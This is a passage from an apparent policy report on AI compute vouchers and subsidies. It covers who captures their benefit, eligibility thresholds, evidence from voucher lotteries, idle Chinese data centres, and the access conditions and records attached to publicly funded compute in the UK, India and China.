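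The market in late 2026 looked more like the shortage. Jeong (정, 2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that H100 rents rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to 7 September, as companies that couldn't get newer chips turned to the four-year-old model. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company then raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from 1 October. A shortage in one place can coexist with idle machines in another, especially if the idle ones are older or need different software.

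Sellers' share of the gain should shrink as high rents encourage companies to build more capacity. That can take years if memory or chip packaging is in short supply, and the companies that supply it may then get much of the gain.

Evidence on how demand responds to price comes mostly from studies of token use. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied use on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models through one account. They estimate a price elasticity of demand just above 1 for a particular model from a particular provider. Demand for tokens as a whole is probably less sensitive to price, since some of that response is users switching between sellers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, describes overall demand as inelastic, but finds that hobbyists and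 developers are much more sensitive to price than large companies with critical tasks.

Buyers who are less sensitive to price keep more of a subsidy but increase their use of compute less. If the demand elasticity in the shortage example fell from 1 to 0.2, buyers' share would rise from 9% to 33%, but the increase in hours rented would fall from 0.9% to 0.7%. A large company can therefore save a lot of money without using much more compute.

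### Vouchers for a small part of the market

The basic formula assumes that everyone gets the subsidy, whereas most vouchers reach only a few of a supplier's customers. If the two groups respond equally to price, the result is:

**recipients' share = 1 − (subsidised share of the market × sellers' share in the basic formula)**

When recipients make up 5% of the market, they keep about 95% of the subsidy even in the shortage example, because a data centre can't charge them much more than its other customers would pay. But total supply barely changes, so most of the recipients' extra compute comes from customers without vouchers, who now pay slightly higher prices. A government that wants to direct scarce compute to particular users may accept this.

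Restricting where people can spend vouchers weakens this protection. *当算力变成消费券* (Shu 舒, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes local token vouchers as credits for designated local platforms. If voucher holders make up half of a platform's market, their share in the shortage example falls to about 55%.

A platform with no competitors gains even more. Weyl and Fabinger show that a small subsidy raises a monopolist's profit by its full amount and also benefits customers. This is possible because a monopolist restricts sales to keep its price high, and the subsidy makes extra sales worthwhile. If demand is linear and each unit costs the same to supply, a $1 subsidy lowers the customer's price by 50 cents and raises the supplier's profit by about $1 per unit. Together, these gains exceed the public spending, but the supplier gets two-thirds of them.

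### Subsidising the model provider's compute

Many AI products depend on a single company's model, so how that company responds to a subsidy matters even when chips are plentiful. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) model a market in which two firms build competing products on one provider's AI, as Harvey and Thomson Reuters did when they built legal assistants on OpenAI's models.

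Each firm cleans its own data and pays the provider to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on that data. More data makes a better product. The firm also pays a fee each time a customer uses the finished product. The provider sets both fees, and the firms choose how much data to use and then compete on price.

For V units of data, the provider spends c<sub>F</sub>V² on compute and the firm spends c<sub>V</sub>V² on preparing the data. Both costs rise faster than the amount of data, because larger training jobs need more communication between chips and larger datasets take disproportionately more work to clean. The government pays a fixed percentage of the provider's compute cost.

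Consumers always gain in this model. The subsidy makes fine-tuning cheaper, so the provider lowers its price, the firms use more data and their products improve. But Qian and colleagues call the subsidy cost-effective only if consumers gain more than the government spends, which requires:

**c<sub>F</sub> + 2c<sub>V</sub> < a threshold that depends on competition between the firms**

When either cost is high, the firms add little data even with the subsidy, so product quality hardly improves. For example, a city that subsidises compute for hospitals may achieve little if preparing medical records is the main expense.

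The threshold is complicated in general, but the algebra becomes simple if the two firms serve separate markets. Let C stand for c<sub>F</sub> + 2c<sub>V</sub>, which must be above 0.5 for the model to have a solution. For a very small subsidy:

**consumers' gain per yuan spent = C ÷ (2C − 1)**

The gain exceeds one yuan only if C is below 1. At C = 0.75 it is 1.50 yuan, and at C = 2 it is 0.67 yuan. The subsidy rate matters too. With c<sub>F</sub> at 0.2 and c<sub>V</sub> at 0.275, so that C is 0.75, the average gain is:

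| Share of compute cost the government pays | Consumers' gain per yuan spent |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.30 yuan |
| 50% | 1.10 yuan |
| 75% | 0.90 yuan |
| 100% | 0.70 yuan |

In this example, consumers' gain minus public spending is largest at a subsidy rate of about 40%, and the subsidy fails the test at rates above about 62%. Qian and colleagues find the same pattern when the firms compete. At high rates, the firms fine-tune so much that the subsidy bill grows faster than the benefit to consumers.

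In this model, the provider always gains from the subsidy. When the subsidy is small, its profit rises by the full amount the government spends, as any monopolist's would. The two firms can lose if compute is expensive. They save little on fine-tuning because they buy little of it, but they pay more to prepare data, and the provider raises its usage fee as their products improve. They can lose only because they compete with each other, since firms in separate markets always gain.

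A fall in compute costs can make a subsidy cost-effective when it wasn't before, because each yuan then pays for more improvement. One passage of the paper recommends subsidies when costs are high, which contradicts the paper's formal result.

The cost-effectiveness test counts only consumers' gains, so a subsidy that fails it could still benefit a country if the provider is domestic. If the provider is foreign, its extra profit goes abroad. The model also has only one provider and leaves out the compute needed for inference. Competing providers would probably pass on more of the subsidy, and a shortage of chips would prevent some of the extra fine-tuning.

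### Subsidising each use of a model

A token voucher lowers the price of using a model, and the developer can respond by changing more than its price. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer that also chooses how open to be, meaning how much information, software and permission it gives other companies to adapt its model.

Their model has two periods. An established developer sets a high or low fee and chooses its openness, and an application company adapts the model for its users. In the second period a rival developer offers another model at the low fee. The application company has learned to work with the original model, which makes staying cheaper, but the developer's openness also makes the rival's model easier to adapt. The company stays if:

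**strength of learning × first-period use ≥ openness**

When learning is weak, the developer charges the high fee, opens its model fully and accepts losing the customer. When learning is stronger, it still charges the high fee but restricts openness to keep the customer. When learning is stronger still, it charges the low fee to encourage use, which builds enough experience for the developer to be more open without losing the customer.

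A subsidy makes the high fee more attractive because the developer earns more on each extra use. The effect depends on what the developer would have done without the subsidy. If learning was just strong enough to make the developer restrict openness, a small subsidy can persuade it to open the model fully and let the customer leave. Both developers, the application company and consumers then gain, before counting the subsidy's cost to the public.

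The harmful case begins with a developer that would have charged the low fee. The subsidy can persuade it to switch to the high fee and restrict openness. Using the example values in the paper and a learning strength of 0.185, the equations give these results:

| | Without subsidy | With subsidy of 0.50 per use |
|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| First-period fee after subsidy | 0.80 | 2.00 |
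| First-period use | 3.43 | 2.08 |
| Second-period use | 8.59 | 8.13 |
| Developer's revenue over both periods | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Public spending | 0 | 5.1 |

The application company pays two and a half times as much per use in the first period, even after the subsidy. Use falls in both periods, so the government spends money and gets less AI adoption.

With these values, the harmful switch happens only at learning strengths between about 0.180 and 0.187, out of a range of 0 to about 0.26. Outside the ranges where the developer changes strategy, its fees stay the same and the application company keeps the whole discount. This is partly because the model allows only two fees. Real developers can raise prices slightly, so they may take some of the subsidy more often but do less damage each time.

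A developer that sells nationally or worldwide is also unlikely to change its prices because one district offers vouchers. A price change becomes more likely if many provinces subsidise the same model, or if a local platform negotiates a special price for voucher users.

Other subsidies have had weaker versions of this problem. Xu and colleagues cite research on American housing vouchers, in which a general increase in the vouchers' value raised rents but did little to improve homes or neighbourhoods. In Malawi, subsidised fertiliser partly replaced fertiliser that farmers would have bought commercially. A compute voucher could similarly raise the price of renting compute, or pay for machines that a company already planned to rent.

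### Concentration in chips, cloud services and models

When a company spends a voucher with a small cloud provider, much of the money can still go to Nvidia. An H100 bought for $34,000 costs 97 cents an hour over four years of continuous use, about a third of its hourly rental price in October 2026. The provider has already paid for its existing chips, so it keeps the extra revenue from any immediate rise in rents. Nvidia gains later if the provider orders more chips. If the subsidy requires Chinese chips, this money goes to Huawei and other domestic designers instead, but buyers may have fewer choices.

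Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than the sale of inference. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of companies selling inference rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 offering some of the same open models. But five American companies owned most of the world's AI compute, and small sellers may rent from them. Competition should still push sellers to pass much of a token subsidy on to users, as long as the sellers can get enough machines.

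Closed models have fewer sellers because the developer decides who can offer them. During the period Demirer and colleagues studied, Microsoft's cloud sold OpenAI's models, while Amazon's and Google's sold Anthropic's. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and was its main training partner. A voucher spent on one of these models therefore supports a developer and a cloud company that often have financial ties.

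The market for models changes quickly. The number of model developers on OpenRouter nearly doubled in 2025, from 43 to 85, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point. Most newcomers released open models, which cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability but never reached 30% of tokens. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who switch easily, so other markets may be more stable.

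Individual companies switch less than these figures suggest. More than half of the firms in the Azure data used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to a single model. This fits Xu and colleagues' assumption that experience ties a company to its supplier.

Vouchers help new firms most when those firms couldn't otherwise afford the compute and can choose among several suppliers with spare capacity. They can also help a new cloud provider win its first customers, if the rules let it take part. Suppliers keep much more of the money when compute is in short supply or their platform has no competitors. A large AI developer may get a refund on machines it would have rented anyway, especially under an uncapped scheme like Shanghai's.

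### Thresholds that exclude small firms

Shu reports that firms in Jiang'an, a district of Wuhan, can get compute vouchers only if they had revenue of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in the previous year or have at least 20 staff. That excludes most teams of fewer than ten people. A new company with no sales would need 20 staff to qualify.

The rule conflicts with the district's other plans. Jiang'an budgets 10 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and another 5 million to support communities of one-person companies, but almost none of those companies could meet the threshold. Wuhan's separate 100 million yuan citywide scheme is open to individual founders in such communities, so a very small firm may qualify for help from the city but not from the district.

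Officials have reasons to set a threshold. Revenue and staff numbers are easy to check and help exclude shell companies set up to collect subsidies. Paying out the same budget in smaller claims also costs more to process. Ten million yuan could pay 20 firms 500,000 yuan each or 500 firms 20,000 each. If each claim costs 2,000 yuan to check, a figure chosen for illustration, checking costs 40,000 yuan for 20 firms and 1 million for 500.

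Revenue and staff numbers are poor measures of whether a company needs compute. A three-person team training a specialised model may need more than a 50-person consultancy. Minimum spending rules, such as Shenzhen's 500,000 yuan a year, fit the subsidy's purpose better, but they also exclude firms that use little compute because they can't afford it. Because small developers are more sensitive to price, excluding them probably also reduces the extra compute use a city gets for its money.

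### Keeping more of the benefit with users

Cities could let people spend vouchers with any supplier that meets basic standards. A supplier that raised its price for voucher holders would then lose them to competitors. Shenzhen's list is open to any supplier that qualifies, but meeting its minimum capacity would take about $10 million of H100s. A lower minimum would admit smaller providers, but officials would have to inspect more companies for false invoices and hidden ties to customers. If a city accepted suppliers from elsewhere, its own data centres would lose some business.

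Price caps are harder to set. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour according to one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). A cap based on advertised prices would do little to restrain suppliers. If the cap were too low, suppliers would rent scarce machines to customers without vouchers instead. Xu and colleagues also point out that a developer could respond to a limit on its fee by making its model less open.

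The government could also pay a fixed amount per GPU-hour instead of a percentage of the bill. With a 30% subsidy, a user who finds a supplier 50 cents an hour cheaper keeps only 35 cents of the saving. If the government pays 90 cents an hour whatever the price, the user keeps all 50 cents. Officials would have to set a separate amount for each type of chip and update it as rental prices change.

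Reserving part of the budget for small firms would stop large applicants from taking all of it. It wouldn't help firms that don't meet the entry rules, so Jiang'an would also have to lower its threshold. Large companies might create small subsidiaries to qualify, and some money could go unspent if few small firms applied. A low cap per company has a similar effect with less paperwork, but it does little for a start-up that needs a large training run.

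Making it easier to switch providers would limit how much any one supplier could raise its prices. A marketplace such as OpenRouter lets software reach many models through one interface for a 5.5% fee on credit purchases, which would be 1,100 yuan on a 20,000 yuan bill. Companies that switch would still have to test the new model, rewrite instructions and retrain staff. In Xu and colleagues' model, the low-fee strategy can disappear if enough experience carries over to a rival, and so can the harmful response to a subsidy. Xu and colleagues don't claim that a particular portability rule would achieve this.

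Some policies can help consumers without a subsidy. In Qian and colleagues' model, stronger competition on quality always benefits consumers. A government might encourage this by punishing false claims about AI products. But stronger competition also lowers the profits of the firms building those products, so a city that wants to attract AI start-ups may still prefer vouchers.

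## What is known about results: uptake, idle capacity and waste

Even a subsidy that a start-up keeps in full brings the public little benefit if the start-up would have rented the same machines anyway. No published study appears to have measured how often that happens with compute vouchers, though randomised trials of vouchers for other business services give some idea. China's half-empty data centres show that capacity can sit idle when governments pay for supply.

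### What would count as success

To succeed, a compute subsidy has to lead to computing that would not otherwise have happened, and that computing has to be useful, for example by producing a new firm, product or research result. If the subsidy is meant to get companies started with AI, its effects should also last after the money stops.

Cities mostly publish other numbers. Qingyang, in Gansu province, reported contact with 8,126 digital companies, agreements with 1,760 of them and 571 local registrations, according to Shu. About 7% of the companies registered, and some of those registrations may just be new branches of existing firms. Guizhou's count of 89 vouchers has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show which contracts depended on the subsidy.

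Token counts are no better, because a token's value varies so much between uses. In September 2025, Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption* described the take-up and effectiveness of China's vouchers as unknown.

A more useful figure would be the cost of each extra yuan of computing:

**public cost per extra yuan = subsidy rate ÷ share of subsidised compute that is extra**

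With a 30% voucher, the government pays 0.38 yuan for each yuan of extra compute if 80% of the subsidised compute is extra, meaning users would not have bought it without the voucher. It pays 3 yuan if only 10% is extra. If users respond to price with an elasticity of 1 and suppliers don't raise their prices, a 30% discount increases use by 43%. In that case, 30% of the subsidised compute is extra, and the government pays 1 yuan for each extra yuan.

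### Voucher lotteries in the Netherlands and Britain

In 2004 the Dutch government offered small and medium-sized firms vouchers worth €7,500 to spend on research at universities and other public institutes. It received 1,044 applications on the first day and chose 100 winners by lottery, so a later difference between winners and losers is probably due to the voucher.

Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg (2006), in *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?*, surveyed 71 firms that won a voucher and 242 that applied but lost. During the voucher period, 62 of the winners (87%) commissioned research, compared with 20 of the losers (8%). Of every ten vouchers, about eight paid for a project that would not have gone ahead at that time, one paid for a project that would have, and one went unused. Each extra project cost the government about €8,300.

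The survey couldn't show whether the projects were worth the money. About three-quarters of the winners contributed nothing themselves, so they had little reason to refuse a low-value project.

A longer-term follow-up by the same researchers, *The effectiveness of the innovation voucher 2004 and 2005* (2007), found some evidence of better production processes but none of new products. In the next year and a half, voucher winners worked with public institutes no more often than losers did. Half of the 2004 winners didn't respond, which makes these results less reliable.

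Roelandt and van der Wiel (2020), in *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers*, used official business records instead of a survey. Twelve years after the lottery, winners did 12% more hours of research and development than losers, employed 12% more people and were 4% more likely to have survived. The effect on productivity was not statistically significant. A first project may have led firms to do more research of their own, even if they didn't return to a university. Roelandt and van der Wiel both worked for the ministry responsible for the scheme, but the random allocation makes their comparison much stronger than an ordinary official review.

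A British trial found a shorter-lived effect. In 2009 and 2010, the Creative Credits scheme gave 150 small firms in the Manchester area £4,000 each to spend on services such as design, and required each to add at least £1,000. What Works Growth, which reviews evidence on local economic policy, reports that the researchers chose the recipients at random from 672 eligible firms and used 301 others as controls.

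*Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) found that nearly all the winners went ahead with their projects, compared with about 12% of the controls. Six months after the projects ended, 72% of winners had recently introduced a new or improved product or service, against 56% of controls. By twelve months the figures were 71% and 63%, and the difference was no longer significant. Winners were also no more likely than controls to keep working with creative businesses.

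A larger British trial randomly assigned vouchers among 1,463 businesses. Over five years, winners generated £114,000 more turnover and 5.9 more jobs than the control group, according to preliminary results in Innovation Growth Lab's *Seeds and saplings* (2026). Neither difference was statistically significant, because outcomes varied so widely among the companies. The vouchers may have had a worthwhile effect that the trial was too small to detect.

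| Trial | Firms | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, from 2004 | 1,044 applicants for 100 vouchers | 79 percentage points more likely to commission research | More research and jobs after 12 years |
| Creative Credits, 2009–10 | 150 winners and 301 controls | More new products after 6 months | No significant difference after 12 months |
| UK innovation vouchers | 1,463 | More partnerships and product development | No significant effect on turnover or jobs over 5 years |

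The larger British study also shows that comparing participants with firms outside a programme can mislead. Participants in the voucher programme generated £478,000 more turnover than similar businesses outside it, over four times the difference between winners and controls. Firms that apply for support tend to be more ambitious or better run, so they would probably have grown faster anyway. A Chinese city would have the same problem if it compared voucher recipients with other local companies.

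### What carries over to compute

The trials show that a small voucher can get firms to buy a service they rarely use. More than half of the firms in the Dutch survey had never commissioned research from a public institute. A token voucher might work similarly for a shop or workshop that has never used AI.

Most compute vouchers are for different customers than the Dutch voucher was. Shenzhen, for example, requires applicants to spend at least 500,000 yuan a year, so its recipients are already buying compute or about to. A company that has to rent machines first and claim later must be able to afford them without the voucher. The Dutch voucher also covered the whole cost of most projects, while a typical compute voucher covers less than half. The share of purchases that would not have happened without the voucher is therefore likely to be well below the Dutch eight in ten, though nobody has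 measured it.

The effects of compute subsidies would be fairly easy to test when applications exceed the budget. The UK planned a ballot for its cloud credits if it received too many good applications, and it can use a partial lottery for supercomputer time. If it holds a ballot, it could compare winners with losers for several years at little extra cost. Chinese cities could also hold ballots and compare the results, instead of reducing every claim or paying claims in date order.

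### Studies of public computing centres

The study that comes closest to evaluating public compute is about China's national supercomputing centres. In *算力基础设施如何影响企业数字技术创新？*, Xie, Cui and colleagues (谢, 崔, 2026) followed 3,636 listed companies from 2007 to 2023. They compared companies in cities where a centre opened with companies elsewhere, before and after the opening. Companies in the host cities applied for about 7% more digital-technology patents, and citations of their patents rose by about 23%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the centres opened, which supports the conclusion that the centres caused the increases. The increase in applications took about four years to appear.

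Computing may not explain all of this increase. Host cities also spent more on science, gave companies more innovation subsidies and attracted more digital workers. The study treats these as ways a centre helps, but a city could do all three without buying a supercomputer. The researchers also didn't observe which companies used the machines. When they used the number of telephones in each city in 1984 to adjust for how the government chose its sites, the estimated effect on applications was almost six times as large, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

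Another study, *“东数西算”工程如何赋能数据要素* (Dong, Dong and Ma 董, 董, 马, 2026), examines Eastern Data, Western Computing, the programme that builds data centres in China's west. It finds that listed companies, especially large ones, made more use of data after the programme began. The researchers measured data use from the text of annual reports, so some of the increase could be a change in what companies chose to write about. Neither study covers the unlisted start-ups that most vouchers are meant to help.

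More compute appears to help academic research somewhat. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) analysed 13,921 papers on language processing and found that those reporting more GPU capacity received more citations on several measures, but GPU capacity explained little of the variation. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found a stronger link when it measured total processing power instead of the number of GPUs. Both results are correlations, and successful groups can obtain more GPUs, so neither paper shows what would happen if a government gave the same machines to a weaker group.

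### Demand and unspent money

India's programme seems to have had far more supply than demand. The 38,231 GPUs on offer in March 2026 could provide, in about ten days, all 9.3 million GPU-hours the government had approved for its 237 projects by August. At the average bid price, a 40% subsidy on those hours would cost about 430 million rupees, less than 1% of the mission's compute budget. The true total may be higher if officials count large grants to model builders separately. The GPUs may also have been busy with other customers, since private companies own them. But the government's decision to buy time in advance suggests that voluntary rentals were too low to satisfy suppliers.

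Demand looks stronger in the UK. Sovereign AI's *We're doubling compute access for the UK's most ambitious AI startups* announced twice as much computing time for start-ups. That suggests start-ups wanted more than the original allocation, though ministers may also have wanted to show support for the industry. Awards are a weaker indicator of demand in the United States, because they depend on how much capacity agencies and companies contribute.

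Unspent money isn't necessarily wasted. When a Dutch firm didn't use a voucher it had won, the government kept the €7,500, although another firm might have made good use of it. The US government had spent only $507 million of its $11 billion for chip research by mid-2026, so the main problem there was delay. A city that spends its whole voucher budget may still have paid false invoices or subsidised machines that the recipient then rented to somebody else, and neither would show up in its spending total.

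### How much of China's compute is idle

The most widely quoted estimate is that some Chinese data centres use only 20% to 30% of their capacity. Guancha's (观察者网) *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) attributes it to a source cited by Reuters. The figure was circulating by September 2025, before most of the recent growth in token use, and was never an estimate for the whole country.

Estimates for AI data centres as a group are slightly higher. A research institute at Inspur, a Chinese server maker, puts average use at about 30%. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) also cites figures from CAICT, a state research institute, showing that AI centres supplied 3.8 billion card-hours in 2025 and users consumed 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. A card-hour is one accelerator available or running for an hour.

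CAICT's figures probably leave out many machines. About 434,000 accelerators running all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s by the end of 2025. The missing machines may include the largest technology companies' machines, which are probably busier. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost none of the cards in its cloud servers were idle.

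According to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), the industry ministry reported a much higher utilisation rate in July 2026, 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide, but did not define it. Both figures could be accurate if they measure different things. Guancha distinguishes five measures, which the table applies to an imaginary centre with room for 1,000 accelerators.

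| Measure | What it counts | Imaginary centre |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Space filled with equipment | 700 accelerators installed (70%) |
| Uptime | Installed machines that stay on | 630 running (90% of those installed) |
| Chip utilisation | How hard the running chips work | 50% load, equal to 315 at full load |
| Effective training use | Output left after delays and failures | 60% of that work, equal to 189 |
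| Commercial use | Compute that brings in orders and cash | Customers pay for 400 (40%) |

The centre could truthfully report either 70% or 19%. Customers may also pay for accelerators they have reserved but aren't using, so commercial use can exceed the chips' actual workload.

One centre in a western city had room for about 1,000 accelerators. Fewer than half the spaces held equipment, and the installed servers ran at under 30% of capacity, so less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use.

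#### The effect of demand in 2026

Rising demand has filled the best machines but has not reached many of the others. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, describes a shortage of advanced compute alongside underused lower- and mid-tier machines. She blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. In November 2026 a Shanghai computing executive was still reporting that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time" (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*).

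No published series measures the same centres in the same way before and after the rise in demand. Official figures also show China's AI computing capacity growing by 16% in three months, from 1,882 exaflops in March 2026 to 2,185 in June, although they come from different agencies. Use would have had to grow as fast to keep the utilisation rate steady. Beijing alone planned to add 50,000 petaflops to its existing 82,000 in the second half of the year, according to Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world’s factory, is now building AI*.

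Part of the problem is how local governments choose projects. Huxiu says they set targets for investment, racks and theoretical computing power, while companies look at card-hours, occupancy and the cost of inference. China had 458 tenders related to AI computing centres in 2024, and even a county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties have been winning new data centres from some major cities.

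Data centres in western China can attract customers. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has cheap electricity and is close to Beijing, and it has attracted large technology companies. Low use is more common where a local government built a centre first and looked for customers later.

### Covering running costs but not depreciation

According to Shu, state-owned computing centres earn enough to pay running costs such as staff and electricity, but not enough to cover depreciation, the yearly loss in the machines' value as they age. A centre in this position isn't saving enough to replace its chips.

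The use a centre needs to break even is:

**break-even utilisation = yearly costs ÷ (accelerators × 8,760 hours × price per hour)**

The western centre with room for 1,000 accelerators costs over 30 million yuan a year to run. If it were full, and we assume each accelerator cost 200,000 yuan and lasted four years, depreciation would be 50 million yuan a year. At an assumed price of 12 yuan an hour per accelerator, income at full use would be about 105 million yuan a year.

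| Costs to cover | Yearly cost | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 30 million yuan | 29% |
| Running costs and depreciation | 80 million yuan | 76% |

At about 30% use, the centre would cover its running costs but lose nearly 50 million yuan a year after depreciation. If competition cut the price to 9 yuan an hour, the centre wouldn't quite cover all its costs even at full use.

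It can still make sense to keep such a centre open, since any customer who pays more than the extra cost of serving them reduces the loss. Vouchers can bring in such customers, but it would take many of them to cover the loss. Raising use from 30% to 40% would add about 10.5 million yuan a year in income, roughly a fifth of the loss, and part of that would be public money from the vouchers.

### Moving work to idle machines

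China plans to connect its computing centres into a national network, so that a customer in Shanghai could use an idle machine in Gansu without arranging it directly. Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, set out three stages for the network in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026).

1. A shared database lists computing resources across the country and updates in real time. About 70% of this work was complete by July 2026.
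2. Over the next five years, the network begins to coordinate jobs within companies or between firms that already cooperate.
3. Jobs move between many suppliers without users needing to know where they run. Gao said this could take one or two decades.

The network therefore can't do much about idle machines yet. A database can show that a centre has 500 free accelerators, but the customer still has to agree a price, transfer the data and get the software working there.

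Distance is manageable for some jobs. Sending 100 terabytes of training data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours, which may be acceptable for a job that lasts weeks. A company could also run overnight document processing in the west. Services that need an immediate reply are harder to move, and companies may not want to send sensitive data to an unfamiliar operator.

Differences between chip brands are harder to overcome, because a job may need new software before it can run on another brand. Selling tokens instead of machine time would help, because the supplier would then adapt the software.

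Connecting small centres also doesn't turn them into a large training cluster, because accelerators training one model must exchange data constantly and long-distance links are much slower than those inside a data centre. Guancha notes that even at a single site, 1,000 accelerators with poor connections can do less useful work than 200 well-tuned ones. The network should be most useful for inference and smaller jobs that can run separately. It won't relieve the shortage of advanced chips for training the largest models.

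## Conditions and records attached to subsidised compute

A government that pays for compute can attach conditions to its use. It can check who the users are and require them to state their purpose, secure their systems, and run safety tests or publish their results. It can also withdraw access if they break the rules. The checks help the government see how AI is being developed, and the threat of losing access helps it enforce the rules.

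A government's power to set conditions on subsidised compute depends on demand. In three months Sovereign AI received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, about 40% more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year if every chip ran continuously. Start-ups competing for such scarce compute will accept a lot of paperwork. India has had trouble finding enough users for its GPUs, so strict conditions there could leave more of them idle.

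### One application, from login to withdrawal

Suppose a British company with 12 employees wants 200,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI to train a model that designs proteins. The model could help find new medicines, but it could also help somebody design a toxin. Under the rules of the 2026 Open Access call, the company would go through these steps:

1. **Login.** An employee registers on the application portal. The UK government's *AIRRPortal guidance* (2025) describes an email option, in which the system verifies the address and then sends a one-time code for each login. This proves that the person controls an email account, but not who they are.
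2. **Application.** The company names everyone who will use the machine, describes the project and its costs, and lists earlier subsidies. It also answers questions about research security, which covers risks such as unsuitable foreign partners. UKRI checks that the company is eligible and shares the application with the government department responsible, according to the *AI open access call*.
3. **Review.** Other applicants score the proposal, including its plan for handling ethical risks.
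4. **Contract.** The company receives an offer letter and accepts the terms by logging in. University of Bristol's *Access Terms* limit it to the project it described. It must have answered any background checks accurately, and can send and receive data only from approved locations.
5. **Use.** The machine's operators log each user's account, computing time and activity, along with the internet address and time of each connection. University of Bristol's *Data Privacy Policy* says they pass usage reports to the funder and to the user's employer.
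6. **Withdrawal.** If the university suspects a breach, it can ask about the company's data and software, stop a running program or suspend access.

Smaller projects get lighter checks. In *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI promises a decision and access within two weeks for awards of 20,000 GPU-hours. An official checks that the project is in scope, would benefit from the machine and has raised no compliance concerns.

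The government can also release compute in stages. Under a route for awards of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, UKRI (2025) treated the first month as a trial for teams that hadn't used a smaller award. These teams got the rest of their compute only after showing that their plan was feasible. UKRI was checking technical competence, but a funder could use the same method to hold back compute until a safety test is done.

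### What the records show

| Record | What the authority learns | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents and team list | The company and its named users | Hidden owners, or a colleague using someone else's account |
| Contract and project description | The agreed purpose and amount of compute | Whether the user keeps to the purpose |
| Usage logs | Which account used the machine, when and for how long | What the finished model can do |
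| Invoices and accounts | The supplier, the price and who paid | Whether the machines did useful work |

The British company would get the compute free, so it would have no invoice for it, but it would have to account for its own spending on the project. Voucher schemes usually produce an invoice for every rental.

Officials in Shanghai could use the model sizes and token counts on the city's voucher form to estimate the arithmetic involved:

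**training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens**

The factor is six because running a model takes two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about three times as many. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 2.6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

The jobs on the city's sample form used 10,190 accelerator-days. If the accelerators were Nvidia A100s running at 40% of their rated speed, they would have done about as many operations as the reported training required, so the claim would be plausible. If the company had reported only 100 billion tokens, about 96% of the computing would be unexplained. In that case, the company might have had many failed runs, inflated its claim or trained another model without declaring it.

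Shanghai collects these figures to decide how much to pay, but an AI regulator would want them too. The commission that runs the vouchers is separate from the internet regulator that registers models, so the two would have to share their records.

### Safety, industrial policy and political control

Most conditions on public compute have little to do with the dangers of the models built with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), which drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, found that the most common requirements were to publish results and to use particular licences. Few programmes restricted later commercial use or asked for a share of profits.

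The table groups the main conditions by purpose. A dash means that no such condition is known.

| Programme | Safety and security | Industrial and research policy | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Background checks, export controls, no shared accounts, ethical review of larger projects | Work must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it | – |
| EuroHPC | – | Users must belong to an organisation in the EU or a participating country; research results must be published | – |
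| IndiaAI | Government oversight | Eligible users only; no resale | – |
| US NAIRR | Varies by agency | US researchers and educators, chosen on merit | – |
| Chinese local schemes | Security assessment for some models | Local presence; sometimes local suppliers | Content rules for registered models |

The British territorial rule comes from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. India's ban on resale keeps a start-up from renting machines at the subsidised price and reselling the time at the market price. The ban also helps officials know who is using the machines, although its main purpose is to protect the subsidy.

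The British terms are strict about who can connect. Users cannot share accounts and must obey British and American export controls if they log in from abroad. The *Cloud access call* for the cloud pilot warns that breaking the operating procedures can lead to criminal penalties, including prison. But Isambard's general terms don't require users to test a finished model for dangerous abilities or report harmful behaviour. The university also makes users responsible for complying with AI law.

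In April 2026 a parliamentarian asked what monitoring and audits prevent people from using AIRR to infringe copyright. The minister cited binding agreements and said that a suspected breach could lead to an investigation or the loss of compute, but didn't mention any routine audit of training data (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

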